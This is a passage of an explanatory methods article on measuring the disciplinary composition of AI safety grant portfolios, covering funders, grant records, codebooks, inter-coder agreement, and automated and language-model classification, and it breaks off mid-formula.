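# Measuring the disciplinary composition of AI safety grant portfolios

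## What is being measured, and from what records?

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether people misuse it or lose control of it. Private donors have paid for much of this work. They have supported engineers who test language models for dangerous behaviour and lawyers who study liability rules, as well as courses, conferences and journalism. The disciplinary composition of that funding is how it is divided among academic fields, such as computer science, law, political science and philosophy.

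A discipline here is a field with its own training, methods and places to publish. A grant portfolio is all the grants that a funder, or a group of funders, made in a stated area and period. The large funders sort their portfolios by subject or type of work, so anyone who wants the split by discipline has to build it from public grant records. Some of these records are more useful for this than others.

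Funders can use the figure to look for gaps. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) gave the organisation's own large share of the money as a reason for other donors to enter, because they could correct its blind spots. It also conceded that the organisation had been slow to expand its funding of technical safety work. Critics who call the field narrow could test that claim against a measured share. An economist or philosopher thinking of applying could see whether people with the same training get grants, although a share of the money is only a rough guide to an applicant's chances.

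### The funders in 2026

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz through their foundation, Good Ventures. It funds technical AI safety (work on making AI systems themselves safe, mostly with machine learning methods), security, and field-building (training, fellowships, events and infrastructure meant to enlarge the field). In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking reported combined commitments to these three areas of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The organisation expected the total to pass $1 billion in 2026. Other totals for 2025 differ because they cover different teams and funds.

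The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises rounds in which invited evaluators recommend grants for wealthy donors to fund. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, was the only donor in the 2025 round. Moskovitz joined him in 2026 and took on $29.03 million of the $63.13 million recommended in the main round. His money therefore now reaches AI safety by more than one route.

The Long-Term Future Fund worked on a much smaller scale and often funded individuals. EA Funds, which ran it, counted more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. It closed the fund in August 2026 and replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund. The Future of Life Institute, which ran an early round of AI safety research grants in 2015, still makes a handful of grants a year. Manifund is a website where applicants post proposals publicly and donors choose which to fund. Some of the money there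 passes through "regrantors", who each have a budget to give away at their own discretion.

Manifund also keeps a running digest of the other funders, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), and the figures below come from the version updated on 1 November. Many are estimates. The $200 million for Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises large donors, was a target on a hiring page that Longview has since taken down.

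| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | 232 | $1B |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | no figure | $200M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | 88 | $64M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | no figure | $100M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | no figure | $40M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | 27 | $20M |
| Future of Life Institute | $7M | 8 | no figure |
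| Manifund | $6M | 144 | $8M |
| Long-Term Future Fund, then Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | 20 | $4M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0 | $250M |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | no figure | $100M |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | 0 | $45M |
| BlueDot Impact | almost nothing | 27 since 2024 | $11M |

Coefficient Giving accounts for a little over 70 percent of the 2025 money in this table. The mix of disciplines its grants support will therefore largely determine the mix for philanthropy as a whole, and errors in classifying them will distort that mix more than errors anywhere else. The rows also overlap. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began giving grants at scale in 2026, received $25.6 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025. When BlueDot passes such money on as a regrant (a grant made from another funder's money), a careless count will include it twice.

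### What a grant record contains

Open Philanthropy's older database had one row per grant, with a title, the organisation, a focus area, the amount and the date. One row is titled "UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research", with the focus area "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" and the amount $2,587,634. The title includes a university and a purpose but no department.

Many older grants have a longer description. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, the organisation wrote a page with a brief summary for most grants from 2012 until mid-2025. These summaries run to a few sentences, some of which only restate the focus area. Open Philanthropy described a $2 million grant to Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, only as support for the institute's research on AI safety. The entry for a smaller grant of $264,666 to the University of Oxford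 is far more useful because it gives the subject (protecting advanced AI systems from cyber theft), the two project leaders and their affiliation with the Blavatnik School of Government.

The summary pages stop just before the period when funding grew fastest. For a grant from 2026, a coder (a person who reads grants and assigns them to categories) often has only the database entry, unless the funder or grantee has written about the grant elsewhere.

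Grantees' names are also useful, because they can be used to look up a person's training, which is one of the better clues to discipline. Open Philanthropy explained in *Our process for publishing grant pages* that from 2023 most pages about grants to individuals would omit the person's name, and that staff had removed some names from older pages. Pages without names give only an amount and a focus area.

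The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes more about the money than about the work it funds. Each row of its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists the donor, the organisation, the sums recommended by each group of evaluators, the total, the charity that receives the money, and a purpose. The purpose is nearly always "General support", which means money for the organisation as a whole rather than for a named project, though the project's name sometimes follows. A few rows name a researcher whose field can be looked up, such as the $170,000 for "Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab" at Cornell University, but most do not.

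The column for the receiving charity can be misleading because many small projects lack charitable status and take donations through a fiscal sponsor, a charity that handles the money for them. Ashgro, Inc. is the receiving charity for AI Safety Camp, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory and a project labelled "Algorithm Design", among others, so its name doesn't indicate any project's discipline. The amounts also need careful reading because they are recommendations. Of the $34.33 million in the 2025 round, $8.83 million was new matching pledges, which the donor pays only if others give first.

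EA Funds set up a database for the Long-Term Future Fund that lists each grant's fund, project summary, grantee and amount. It replaced payout reports in which fund managers had explained their reasons for making grants. The managers found those reports slow to write, and the database was meant to stay more current. The change made grants harder to classify by discipline, because managers' explanations usually contain more detail about a project's methods than a one-line summary can.

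Manifund's record is the fullest because applicants' proposals stay online. Its index of regrantors lists each project with its amount and month. The entries include $13,000 for a "History of ideas concerning the future" and $85,000 toward a feature film about people gradually losing power to AI. A coder can assign the history project to a discipline with some confidence, but the film's topic doesn't suggest an obvious one.

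General foundations complicate this further because they file AI safety grants under headings made for other purposes. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* page lists two grants for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading scientists. Packard filed the 2025 grant under "Special Initiatives" and the 2026 grant under "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance". A programme label reflects how a foundation organises its budget that year, so it can change even when the work stays the same.

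Researchers who want all these records in one place can start with Manifund's *Trace*, an open database, downloadable as a spreadsheet, that combines funders' lists, tax filings and recipients' disclosures. By November 2026 it held more than 4,900 grants worth $3.5 billion. AI assigned most of the subject tags, which Manifund says may be inaccurate. For funders that do not report their giving, the database contains Manifund's best guesses at annual totals, which can't be assigned to a discipline because they don't identify recipients or projects.

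### What the records leave out

Coefficient Giving says that its database lists the vast majority of its grants, but the few it omits may still account for much of the money. Manifund found no entry for the $160 million that Coefficient Giving approved for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). The database also lacked more than $70 million for the technical laboratory Redwood Research and $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that will draw top mathematicians into AI safety. It showed $240.6 million for the main AI fund in 2026 up to the autumn, while Coefficient Giving reported committing $352 million to technical safety, security and field-building in August alone. Delay probably explains part of the gap, since entries usually appear some months after the grant. Until they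 do, a tally of 2026 will miss the largest technical grants, and a single missing institute could account for most of the money for mathematics.

Other omissions are deliberate, and they probably affect some fields more than others. Open Philanthropy gave three reasons for keeping a grant private: the grantee's safety, a request for privacy, and the chance that opponents would use the information against work on a contentious political issue. The political reason applies much more to advocacy and policy work than to machine learning experiments. If withheld grants are disproportionately for such work, public records understate the share of law and political science by an amount that nobody outside the funder can determine.

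The Long-Term Future Fund's public database omits about 15 percent of the fund's grants and 14 percent of the money granted. Manifund calculated this gap by comparing the database, which had 700 grants totaling $30.6 million, with the fund's payout chart, which showed 823 grants totaling $35.5 million. The successor fund intends to leave private grants out of its database but include them in its aggregate reports, so the size of the gap would still be visible.

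Some funders publish little or no information about individual grants. The OpenAI Foundation said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but it had released no list of them by November. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund's Manifund account lists 17 grants for 2025 totalling $1.75 million, compared with an estimated $15 million from all the fund's channels.

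Even a complete list of payments would not show how a grantee spends the money. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety $1,866,559 in general support and described the centre's work as research, field-building and advocacy. The public entry has no budget by project or staff member, so readers cannot tell from it how much went to computer scientists, lawyers or event organisers. The RAND Corporation, a large American policy research institute, received a $6 million gift for its president to spend at his discretion. He assigned it to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, but public records do not trace the money any further.

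The records include almost no rejected applications. One exception is grantmaking.ai, an initiative housed at Manifund, which reported funding 33 of 581 applications in its first round. Figures like these, broken down by discipline, would show whether a field gets little money because funders reject its applications or because few of its members apply. Without them, a low share could have either explanation, and the two have very different implications for a prospective applicant.

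The lists also change after publication. In autumn 2026, the 2025 total for Coefficient Giving's GCR Opportunities Fund dropped from $97.0 million to $85.0 million within two weeks, apparently because staff had moved or re-dated grants. A tally can therefore be repeated only if whoever made it keeps a dated copy of the data.

### Discipline, topic and activity

Suppose a political scientist wins a grant to survey machine learning researchers about how governments should regulate AI, then presents the results at a computer science conference. The topic, or what the work is about, is AI governance (the laws, policies and institutions that steer AI). The activity, or what the money pays someone to do, is research. The discipline is political science if we classify the grant by the grantee's training, but computer science if we classify it by where the results were presented.

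All of these descriptions are correct, but a table that mixes them will produce meaningless results. The most common shortcut is to read "technical" as computer science and "governance" as political science. This works for many grants, but not for Tsimerman's institute, whose topic is technical AI safety and whose discipline is mathematics. The Oxford project on cyber theft is harder to classify. Its subject is computer security, but its leaders work in a school of government, and the brief public description does not make clear whether their methods come from computing, security studies or both.

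Funders' own categories do not show which disciplines receive the money, because they are designed around strategy. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen divided Coefficient Giving's work into visibility, safeguards and capacity. Visibility includes tests of what AI models can do, forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive, and journalism. Safeguards includes both interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and proposals for legislation. Capacity mainly covers fellowships, courses and events on any topic. Computer scientists and lawyers could each be funded under any of the three, so the safeguards total is very little help in estimating how much went to either profession.

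Tallies by outsiders have also mostly sorted grants by cause. The *Effective Altruism Forum* post *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, for example, sorted the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grantees into AI, biosecurity and other causes. This helps identify which grants belong in an AI safety portfolio, since the fund also paid for DNA screening and longevity projects, but it doesn't break down the AI funding by discipline.

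### The standard lists of disciplines

Using an established list of research disciplines avoids arguments about what counts as a field. The most widely used list comes from the Frascati Manual, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) guide to measuring research and development. Its six broad fields are natural sciences, engineering and technology, medical and health sciences, agricultural and veterinary sciences, social sciences, and humanities and the arts. Computer and information sciences are a subfield of the natural sciences. Law, economics, psychology and political science come under the social sciences, and philosophy comes under the humanities.

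Australia and New Zealand have a more detailed list, the Fields of Research codes. *Recategorising research* (Porter, Hawizy and Hook, 2022) explains that the list follows the structure of the Frascati Manual and has three levels. A two-digit code marks a division such as "Biomedical and Clinical Sciences", a four-digit code marks a group within it such as "Cardiovascular medicine and haematology", and a six-digit code marks a narrow field such as "Haematology". The same system has separate codes for the type of activity and for the social or economic objective of the research, so it can record a project's field, type and purpose separately, whereas grant databases tend to merge them.

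Neither the OECD list nor the Australian and New Zealand codes fit AI safety well. At the OECD's second level, almost all technical AI safety falls under computer and information sciences, along with database design and computer graphics, so finding that most technical money goes there would be true but uninformative. The Australian and New Zealand codes do better, with separate groups for artificial intelligence and machine learning, but it is hard to tell from a grant summary which of the two applies. AI governance has the opposite problem, because its practitioners are spread across law, political science, economics and public administration. Some theoretical work on how an ideal reasoning agent would behave draws on mathematics, philosophy and computer science at once, so any single code for it will seem arbitrary to some readers.

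A larger mismatch is that both lists classify research, while a good part of an AI safety portfolio pays for something else. In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $783,000 for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. The grant supports reporting, and media scholars may receive none of it, even though it could be classified under media and communications. A classification of AI safety grants needs one category for money with no academic discipline and another for money whose discipline cannot be determined from the record. These should stay separate because better records would shrink only the second.

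The level of detail also has to suit the evidence. Porter and colleagues described how Dimensions, a commercial database of publications and grants, uses machine learning to assign field codes. Its developers stopped at four-digit codes because they lacked enough training data to assign six-digit codes reliably. They started with grant proposals, which had word limits, and turned to publications as a richer source partly because the grant texts were short. An AI safety coder with a sentence or two per grant has even less information, and will usually do best with a dozen or so broad disciplines.

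### The share of a discipline

With a portfolio and a list of disciplines in hand, the quantity sought is simple to define. Call the amount of grant *i* *aᵢ*, and the fraction of that grant assigned to discipline *d* *fᵢ,d*. The discipline's share of the money is

share of money for *d* = Σ (*aᵢ* × *fᵢ,d*) ÷ Σ *aᵢ*

where both sums run over every grant in the portfolio. The fractions for any one grant must add up to one, counting the categories for no discipline and for unknown discipline. This practice of splitting a grant is called fractional counting, and it keeps the shares from adding up to more than 100 percent. The corresponding share of grants ignores their size:

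share of grants for *d* = Σ *fᵢ,d* ÷ *N*

where *N* is the number of grants.

Three of the grants described above total $4,131,225 and can serve as a small example portfolio. We assign the $2 million for Mila wholly to computer science and split the $264,666 for Oxford between computer science and political science, guessing that the split is even. We class the $1,866,559 for the Center for AI Safety as unknown because it was general support. Computer science then has 51.6 percent of the money, political science has 3.2 percent, and 45.2 percent is unknown. By number of grants, the shares are 50 percent, 16.7 percent and 33.3 percent. Political science's share is about five times as large by number of grants as by money because its only grant is small.

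Computer science's share depends on whether the denominator includes money whose discipline is unknown. Leaving that money out would raise the share to 94.2 percent, with the same three grants and the same coding decisions, and would hide how much is unknown.

A portfolio's composition can look very different when measured by money rather than by number of grants. BlueDot Impact had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, totaling $9.15 million. Coefficient Giving's single grant to Resolution is more than seventeen times that sum. If a portfolio contained both, its composition by number of grants would mostly reflect BlueDot's recipients, while its composition by money would mostly reflect Resolution. A funder who wants to know where the money goes needs the share of money, but an individual applicant may learn more from the count.

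## How is a grant classified from its description?

The most direct way to classify a grant by discipline is to read the funder's description and assign a category under written rules. Most evidence on how well this works comes from medicine and general science, where funders usually publish an abstract for each grant. AI safety funders often publish only one line, so this method leaves more of their grants unclassified.

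### Choosing what to count

Coders first have to decide what counts as one grant. *National Institutes of Health funding for venous thromboembolism research* (Coute, Toy and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,114 awards for research into blood clots in the veins between 2015 and 2024, but only 490 after leaving out renewals. Counting renewals as separate grants distorts a share of grants, because a project renewed every year counts again each time, but it doesn't distort a share of the money, because the dollars add up to the same total either way.

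The unit of classification can also be smaller than a grant. *A Supervised Machine Learning Approach for Assessing Grant Peer Review Reports* (Okasa, de León and colleagues, 2024) classifies reviewers' reports for the Swiss National Science Foundation one sentence at a time. This suits a report that covers the applicant, the methods and the likely impact in turn. It makes less sense for a portfolio, because funders assign money to whole grants, not to sentences in their descriptions.

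Some researchers leave out the grants that are hardest to classify. *AI versus human coding of NIH grant abstracts* (Alkhatib, Jiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT with human coders on opioid research, but included only 45 of 125 grants. It excluded training grants, research centres and infrastructure because these often have several aims. A tally of AI safety funding would miss much of the money if it did the same, so its rules have to cover general support and field-building.

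### Writing the codebook

A codebook is the written list of categories and rules that coders follow. The codebook Coute and colleagues used has ten criteria for counting a grant as research on venous clots and six for excluding it. For example, it excludes studies of general inflammation unless they focus explicitly on these clots. Exclusions like this settle borderline cases on which coders would otherwise disagree.

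Rules for classifying grants by discipline should be based on the methods a project uses, because its subject often belongs to several fields. Official guidance can blur the distinction between method and subject. James Cook University, in *Fields of Research (FoR)*, tells its researchers that the Australian and New Zealand codes sort research by methodology, but also that the code usually answers what someone is researching, which is closer to a topic. A team that runs experiments on language models to inform liability law could choose computer science under the first description and law under the second.

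The categories should also overlap as little as possible. *Using Artificial Intuition in Distinct, Minimalist Classification of Scientific Abstracts* (2025) notes that several labels per abstract help someone exploring a literature, but a portfolio manager wants to find each abstract only once. A list with both "machine learning" and "computer science" does not work for the manager unless the codebook states which one takes priority.

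A codebook for AI safety grants might begin like this:

| Category | Assign it when | Do not assign it when |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | the project builds, trains or tests AI systems | the text mentions AI only as the subject |
| Law | the project analyses statutes, cases, treaties or liability | an organisation campaigns for a bill |
| Philosophy | the project argues about concepts, values or rational choice | the text only mentions ethics |
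| Political science | the project studies institutions, states or public opinion | the project only briefs officials |
| No academic discipline | the money pays for journalism, events, advocacy or operations | research is a stated part of the work |
| Insufficient information | the text names no method or field | the text supports a reasonable choice |

The codebook must also state what evidence coders may use. In the opioid comparison, human coders saw only the abstract, so that they had the same information as ChatGPT. This rule can greatly change the result. Earlier we classified Open Philanthropy's $2 million grant to Mila as computer science based on what Mila is known for, although the description mentioned only research on AI safety. A coder limited to the description would have to choose "insufficient information", which would raise the unknown share of that three-grant portfolio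 from 45.2 to 93.6 percent.

Both rules are defensible, but they measure different things. If coders use no outside knowledge at this step, they can later check the classification against the grantee's affiliation and publications. Agreement between the methods means much less if coders have already looked up the grantee.

### Grants that span several disciplines

Applicants to the Australian Research Council choose the detailed field codes that fit their project. The council then combines the proportions for those codes to find one main field. About 75 projects, mostly old ones, have no code, and the council counts them as "Not specified".

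A project's main field can depend on how broad the categories are. Suppose a project is 40 percent machine learning, 35 percent political science and 25 percent policy and administration. Machine learning is the largest group, but the other two both belong to the Human Society division, which therefore has 60 percent. The project counts as computing in a detailed table and as social science in a broad one.

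Choosing one main field also hides disciplines that usually make up a smaller part of a grant. If philosophy makes up a fifth of each of ten equal grants and computer science the rest, philosophy's share of the portfolio is zero under a main-field rule and 20 percent under fractional counting. Fractional counting represents small fields better, but AI safety funders rarely publish proportions, so coders have to guess them. An even split is the easiest guess for other coders to reproduce. The codebook should allow it only when the description contains clear signs of both disciplines, or coders will split grants whenever they feel unsure. If they also record a main field, readers can calculate the shares under either rule.

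### Piloting and double coding

Coders should try the rules on a small sample before using them on the whole portfolio. Okasa and colleagues developed their codebook over eleven rounds of coding, studied the disagreements after each round, and ended with twelve categories. They drew 2,000 sentences at random for the final set, then another 1,000 in equal numbers from the five parts of the review form to find more examples of rare categories. A pilot for AI safety similarly needs extra grants from rare disciplines. If philosophy accounts for 3 percent of grants, a random sample of 50 will contain only one or two philosophy grants on average, too few to test the rule.

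Coders can be trained at the same stage. Alkhatib and colleagues gave coders three training sessions and practice cases, and required at least 90 percent agreement before anyone coded independently.

Two people then code the same grants without seeing each other's answers. In *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026), a survey of software engineering research, two people did this for 100 papers. They agreed 65.9 percent of the time when choosing among 22 research problems and 86.4 percent of the time when choosing among three broad approaches.

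Coders' training may affect how they classify a description. In *When AI Meets Science* (2026), five people with backgrounds in engineering, social science and life science coded 911 abstracts, with three people coding each one. Their agreement was fairly low, and the paper suggests their different backgrounds as one possible reason. When coding AI safety grants, a philosopher and a computer scientist may disagree more than two computer scientists would, but their disagreements would expose assumptions that two computer scientists might share.

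### Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement can look impressive when one category dominates. Suppose two coders each label 85 of 100 grants "machine learning", and their labels match on 90:

| | Second coder: machine learning | Second coder: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: machine learning | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| First coder: other | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. If *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* the agreement expected by chance,

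κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) ÷ (1 − *pₑ*)

If each coder handed out labels at random in these proportions, both would choose "machine learning" for 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 of the grants. They would both choose "other" for 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225. Chance agreement is therefore 0.745, and

κ = (0.90 − 0.745) ÷ (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The coders achieved about 61 percent of the possible improvement over chance. In the table, 20 grants were labelled "other" by at least one coder, and the coders agreed on only half of those. If each coder had instead labelled 50 grants "machine learning", the same 90 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

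The software engineering survey shows the same effect. Its two coders agreed much more often on the three broad approaches than on the 22 problems, but the kappas were close, at 0.68 and 0.62. Chance alone would have produced agreement on more than half the papers for the approaches and on less than a tenth for the problems.

Small disciplines need their own kappa because a single overall figure mostly reflects the large ones. Suppose two coders each label three of 100 grants "philosophy" but have only one of those grants in common. They agree on whether the label applies for 96 of the 100 grants, but kappa for philosophy is only 0.31. A high kappa shows only that the coders apply the rules alike. They could agree perfectly while both misclassifying every essay on AI values as computer science.

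### Settling disagreements and publishing the codes

Researchers settle disagreements between coders in several ways. In *Limited knowledge exchange across biological subfields in agent-based modelling* (2026), the two coders first reread the abstract, and the third author decided if they still disagreed. Okasa and colleagues gave each sentence to three coders and took the majority view. Coders can also discuss their disagreements, although a senior colleague may prevail for reasons unrelated to the grant. Researchers should calculate the agreement figure from the original codes, since it is 100 percent by design once disagreements are settled.

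Publishing the codes lets readers find mistakes and try other classification rules. Coute and colleagues released their full categorised dataset and code, and the Swiss team released its codebook and models. For AI safety grants, a useful file would list each grant's identifier and amount, both coders' original choices, the final code, the words that supported it, and a saved copy of the description.

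### Abstracts and one-line entries

Of the 2,250 NIH grants that Coute and colleagues found, only one lacked an abstract, and they excluded it because they could not classify it. An abstract normally describes a question and a method, which is often enough to identify a discipline. The stated purpose of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 recommendations is nearly always "general support", which describes neither. A coder following a strict rule would have to put most of them under "insufficient information".

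Leaving those grants unknown is frustrating, but forcing a choice encourages made-up answers. Sanaei and Rajabzadeh (2025), in *Depth and Autonomy*, asked GPT-5 for one to ten pieces of evidence that a seventh-century letter of political advice favoured a two-chamber legislature. The letter contains no such evidence, but the model produced an average of 7.36 pieces over 50 runs. When the researchers allowed the model to answer that there was none, the average fell to 0.16.

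A coding form without an "insufficient information" option could lead coders to guess the discipline of "general support" grants. They would likely choose computer science, because it is the most familiar discipline in AI safety. Computer science, already the largest field, would then be credited with money from the grants whose records contain the least information.

### Keyword rules

The simplest automated method assigns a grant to a discipline whenever its text contains certain words. Anyone can inspect and repeat such a rule, but words have several meanings. Coute and colleagues searched for eight medical terms, such as "deep vein thrombosis", and found 2,130 usable grants. Only 52.3 percent remained after a language model applied their codebook. The rest mentioned clots but did not meet the codebook's definition of research on venous clots.

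Those search terms were precise medical names, but the vocabulary of AI safety is looser. A search for "law" will also find work on scaling laws, which describe how models improve as they get larger. An essay on whether a machine can have obligations will be missed by a search for "philosophy" if its description never uses the word. Such misses are more likely when the text is short, which is also a problem when coding from grant names, as Tom Barnes did in an existing tally. Keywords are therefore better for finding candidates for a person to read than for assigning final codes.

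### Trained classifiers and the Dimensions database

A trained classifier learns from examples that people have coded. The one in Dimensions, a commercial database of grants and publications, first turns each text into a list of words and short phrases, giving more weight to terms that are frequent in that text but rare elsewhere. For each field, a support vector machine then finds the boundary that best separates that field's examples from the rest. The classifier uses these boundaries to score a new text for each field.

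Such a classifier can learn unintended patterns from its training examples. Porter and colleagues tried to represent every field about equally in the training set, and an early version of their classifier learned to make all fields about the same size by moving articles out of those that seemed too full. They corrected this by changing the training set to match how much each field actually publishes. The original error would be especially damaging in AI safety, where it would move grants from computer science to small disciplines such as philosophy.

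Every text in that training set also had only one code, so the early versions gave each new text only one. A classifier like this can't identify mixed grants, even when their descriptions are clear.

Many grants get no code. In 2022, Porter and colleagues reported that Dimensions assigned a Fields of Research code to 64.5 percent of its grants under the old method and 67.8 percent under the new one. (The counts in their table give 64.9 percent for the old method.) The new method left about 2 million of 6.27 million grants without a code. Grants had the lowest coverage of any record type in the database. Coverage was 80.7 percent for journal articles and 92 percent for policy documents.

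Short or missing text probably explains part of this. The Health Research Alliance's *Research Categories in HRA Analyzer* (2020) states that the Dimensions algorithm works from the award's title and abstract. Dimensions says its information on a grant depends on what the funder releases. A portfolio with many one-line entries would probably have lower coverage than the database as a whole.

Digital Science, the company behind Dimensions, does not appear to have published a newer coverage figure. Subscribers could calculate one by using the Dimensions query language to filter for grants with an empty field code. Coverage does not measure whether the codes are correct, and Porter and colleagues did not publish a detailed test of accuracy.

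Their comparison of the old and new codes gives some idea of how unstable the labels can be. Of the articles with the old code for law, only 64.9 percent moved to the new code for law, while 13.7 percent moved to Human Society, the division that includes political science. Part of this reclassification came from changes in the scheme and part from the improved classifier. A trend in law's share that spans the switch between codes could therefore have little to do with what researchers were working on.

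### Large language models as coders

A large language model can apply a codebook in ordinary English without any coded examples. Coute and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini their rules and one abstract at a time, and had it write a rationale before choosing a label. The cost is small. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models*, Cinar, Ozkose and colleagues (2026) spent less than $10 per model to extract information from 536 full papers, which had taken human reviewers about a year.

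Several recent projects compared models' classifications with people's. The table gives their kappas, including those from *Science or advocacy?*, which used a model to look for policy claims and calls to action in health research.

| Work and task | Humans with each other | Model with humans |
|---|---|---|
| *Are We Just Applying LLMs?*, 22 problems | 0.62 | 0.64 to 0.80 |
| *Are We Just Applying LLMs?*, three approaches | 0.68 | 0.59 to 0.68 |
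| *Science or advocacy?*, abstracts | 0.90 | 0.77 to 0.88 |
| Coute and colleagues, NIH grants | 0.95 | 0.71 for all three coders together |

The model did about as well as another person where people often disagreed, but it added errors where people agreed almost perfectly. The NIH figure overstates the model's agreement with people because it includes the near-perfect agreement between the two humans. The model's agreement with either person was probably closer to 0.6. The NIH check covered 163 grants from a single year. The reviewers in *Science or advocacy?* could see the model's answers, which may have raised agreement.

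None of these tasks involved choosing an academic discipline, which seems to be harder. Cinar and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on about 20 kinds of information, including the disciplines of each paper's authors. Overall accuracy was about 78 percent for GPT-4.1 and about 82 percent for GPT-5. For the main disciplines it was 52.5 and 60.2 percent, and for narrower ones 32.4 and 37.4 percent, the lowest scores in the test.

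Those discipline scores measure overlap, so a model that listed only computer science when the reviewers listed public health and computer science would score 50 percent. The models may also have had trouble reading authors' details from PDF files, and the human answers were uncertain too, with average agreement of 74 percent before a third reviewer was involved. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a model's general accuracy applies to disciplines.

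Shahi and Hummel (2026), in *Automating Categorization of Scientific Texts with In-Context Learning and Prompt-Chaining*, got better results for broad fields. They tested four openly available models on 24,911 titles and abstracts, and had them choose a domain first, then a subject within it, then a topic. The best model was right 90.1 percent of the time for four domains, 80.5 percent for 14 subjects and about 50 percent for 40 topics. This supports using a short list of disciplines. But the dataset had no arts and humanities texts, so the study did not test how well the models recognise philosophy.

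Most of the models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Anyone using a newer model still has to test it on AI safety grants, and no model can identify a grant's discipline if the description doesn't indicate it.

### Common and rare categories

Overall accuracy can hide failure on rare categories, so researchers often report an F1 score for each one. F1 combines precision, the fraction of grants given a label that deserve it, with recall, the fraction of grants deserving the label that get it:

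F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. A coder that finds every philosophy grant but is wrong nine times out of ten when it uses that label has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.1 and an F1 of 0.18.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for post-publication peer review*, tested how well models could match the codes experts had assigned to biomedical articles, choosing among 11 codes after reading the abstracts. The common code "New Finding" reached an F1 of 0.876. "Controversial" scored at most 0.226 across all models and prompts, and "Refutation" ranged from 0.001 to 0.289. The researchers attributed these low scores to the rarity of the codes and the difficulty of making such judgements from an abstract. In an AI safety portfolio, philosophy and law grants may also be rare and hard to identify from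 their descriptions.

A high F1 for a common category can be nearly meaningless. If 85 percent of grants are machine learning, a coder that labels every grant "machine learning" has an F1 of 92 percent and a kappa of zero. *When AI Meets Science* reported an F1 of 94.6 percent for identifying methods in abstracts, but its kappas were low enough to suggest weak agreement.

### How language models go wrong

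Language models tend to overuse a label that loosely fits everything. In *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Deductive Qualitative Coding* (2025), ChatGPT sorted legal cases by policy topic and chose "Law and Crime" more often than human coders did. The researchers had to tell it to use that label only when no other category clearly applied. Almost all AI governance grants mention regulation, so a model could easily label political science or economics grants as law.

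Running the model again won't necessarily reveal such errors. When Sanaei and Rajabzadeh had a model code published papers five times each, some mistakes appeared in all five runs. The model repeatedly confused classifying texts with extracting information from them, and they found worked examples could correct this. In *Science or advocacy?*, kappa between repeated runs was 0.90 to 0.98, well above the model's agreement with the lead human reviewers.

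Comparing different models is a stronger check. In *Beyond human gold standards*, Courvoisier, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues (2025) tested this on 1,020 abstracts of medical trials. They accepted an answer only when enough small models gave the same one, and otherwise left the case undecided. For grants, a person could read the undecided cases, but should also check some of the agreed ones because models can share a mistake.

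Readers' ratings of a description are a poor substitute for testing its accuracy. Alkhatib and colleagues asked people to rate descriptions of what was new in each NIH project without telling them who wrote each one. On a five-point scale for detail, ChatGPT's descriptions averaged 4.47 and the human coders' averaged 3.33. But longer descriptions tended to score higher, and nobody checked either set against known correct answers.

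AI safety portfolios are small enough for people to code by hand. The six funders with 2025 grant counts in the first section's table made about 520 grants that year. Two people could code that many, especially since each grant needs only one decision and most descriptions are short. Models would save more time on a larger collection, such as the 4,900 grants in Manifund's *Trace*, or could serve as a third coder that flags possible mistakes.

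### Correcting a share for coding errors

A few errors in a large category can swamp a small one. Suppose philosophy's true share is 3 percent of 1,000 grants. A coder catches 70 percent of the philosophy grants and wrongly labels 3 percent of the others as philosophy. On average, the results are:

| | Labelled philosophy | Labelled something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy grants | 21 | 9 | 30 |
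| Other grants | 29.1 | 940.9 | 970 |
| Total | 50.1 | 949.9 | 1,000 |

The observed share of philosophy grants is 5.0 percent, two-thirds higher than the true share, even though the coder missed nearly a third of the philosophy grants. More than half the grants labelled "philosophy" belong to other disciplines. Overall accuracy is still 96 percent, but F1 for philosophy is only 0.52.

If we know the error rates, we can work backwards. Call the fraction of philosophy grants caught *s* and the fraction of other grants wrongly labelled *f*. Then

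true share = (observed share − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

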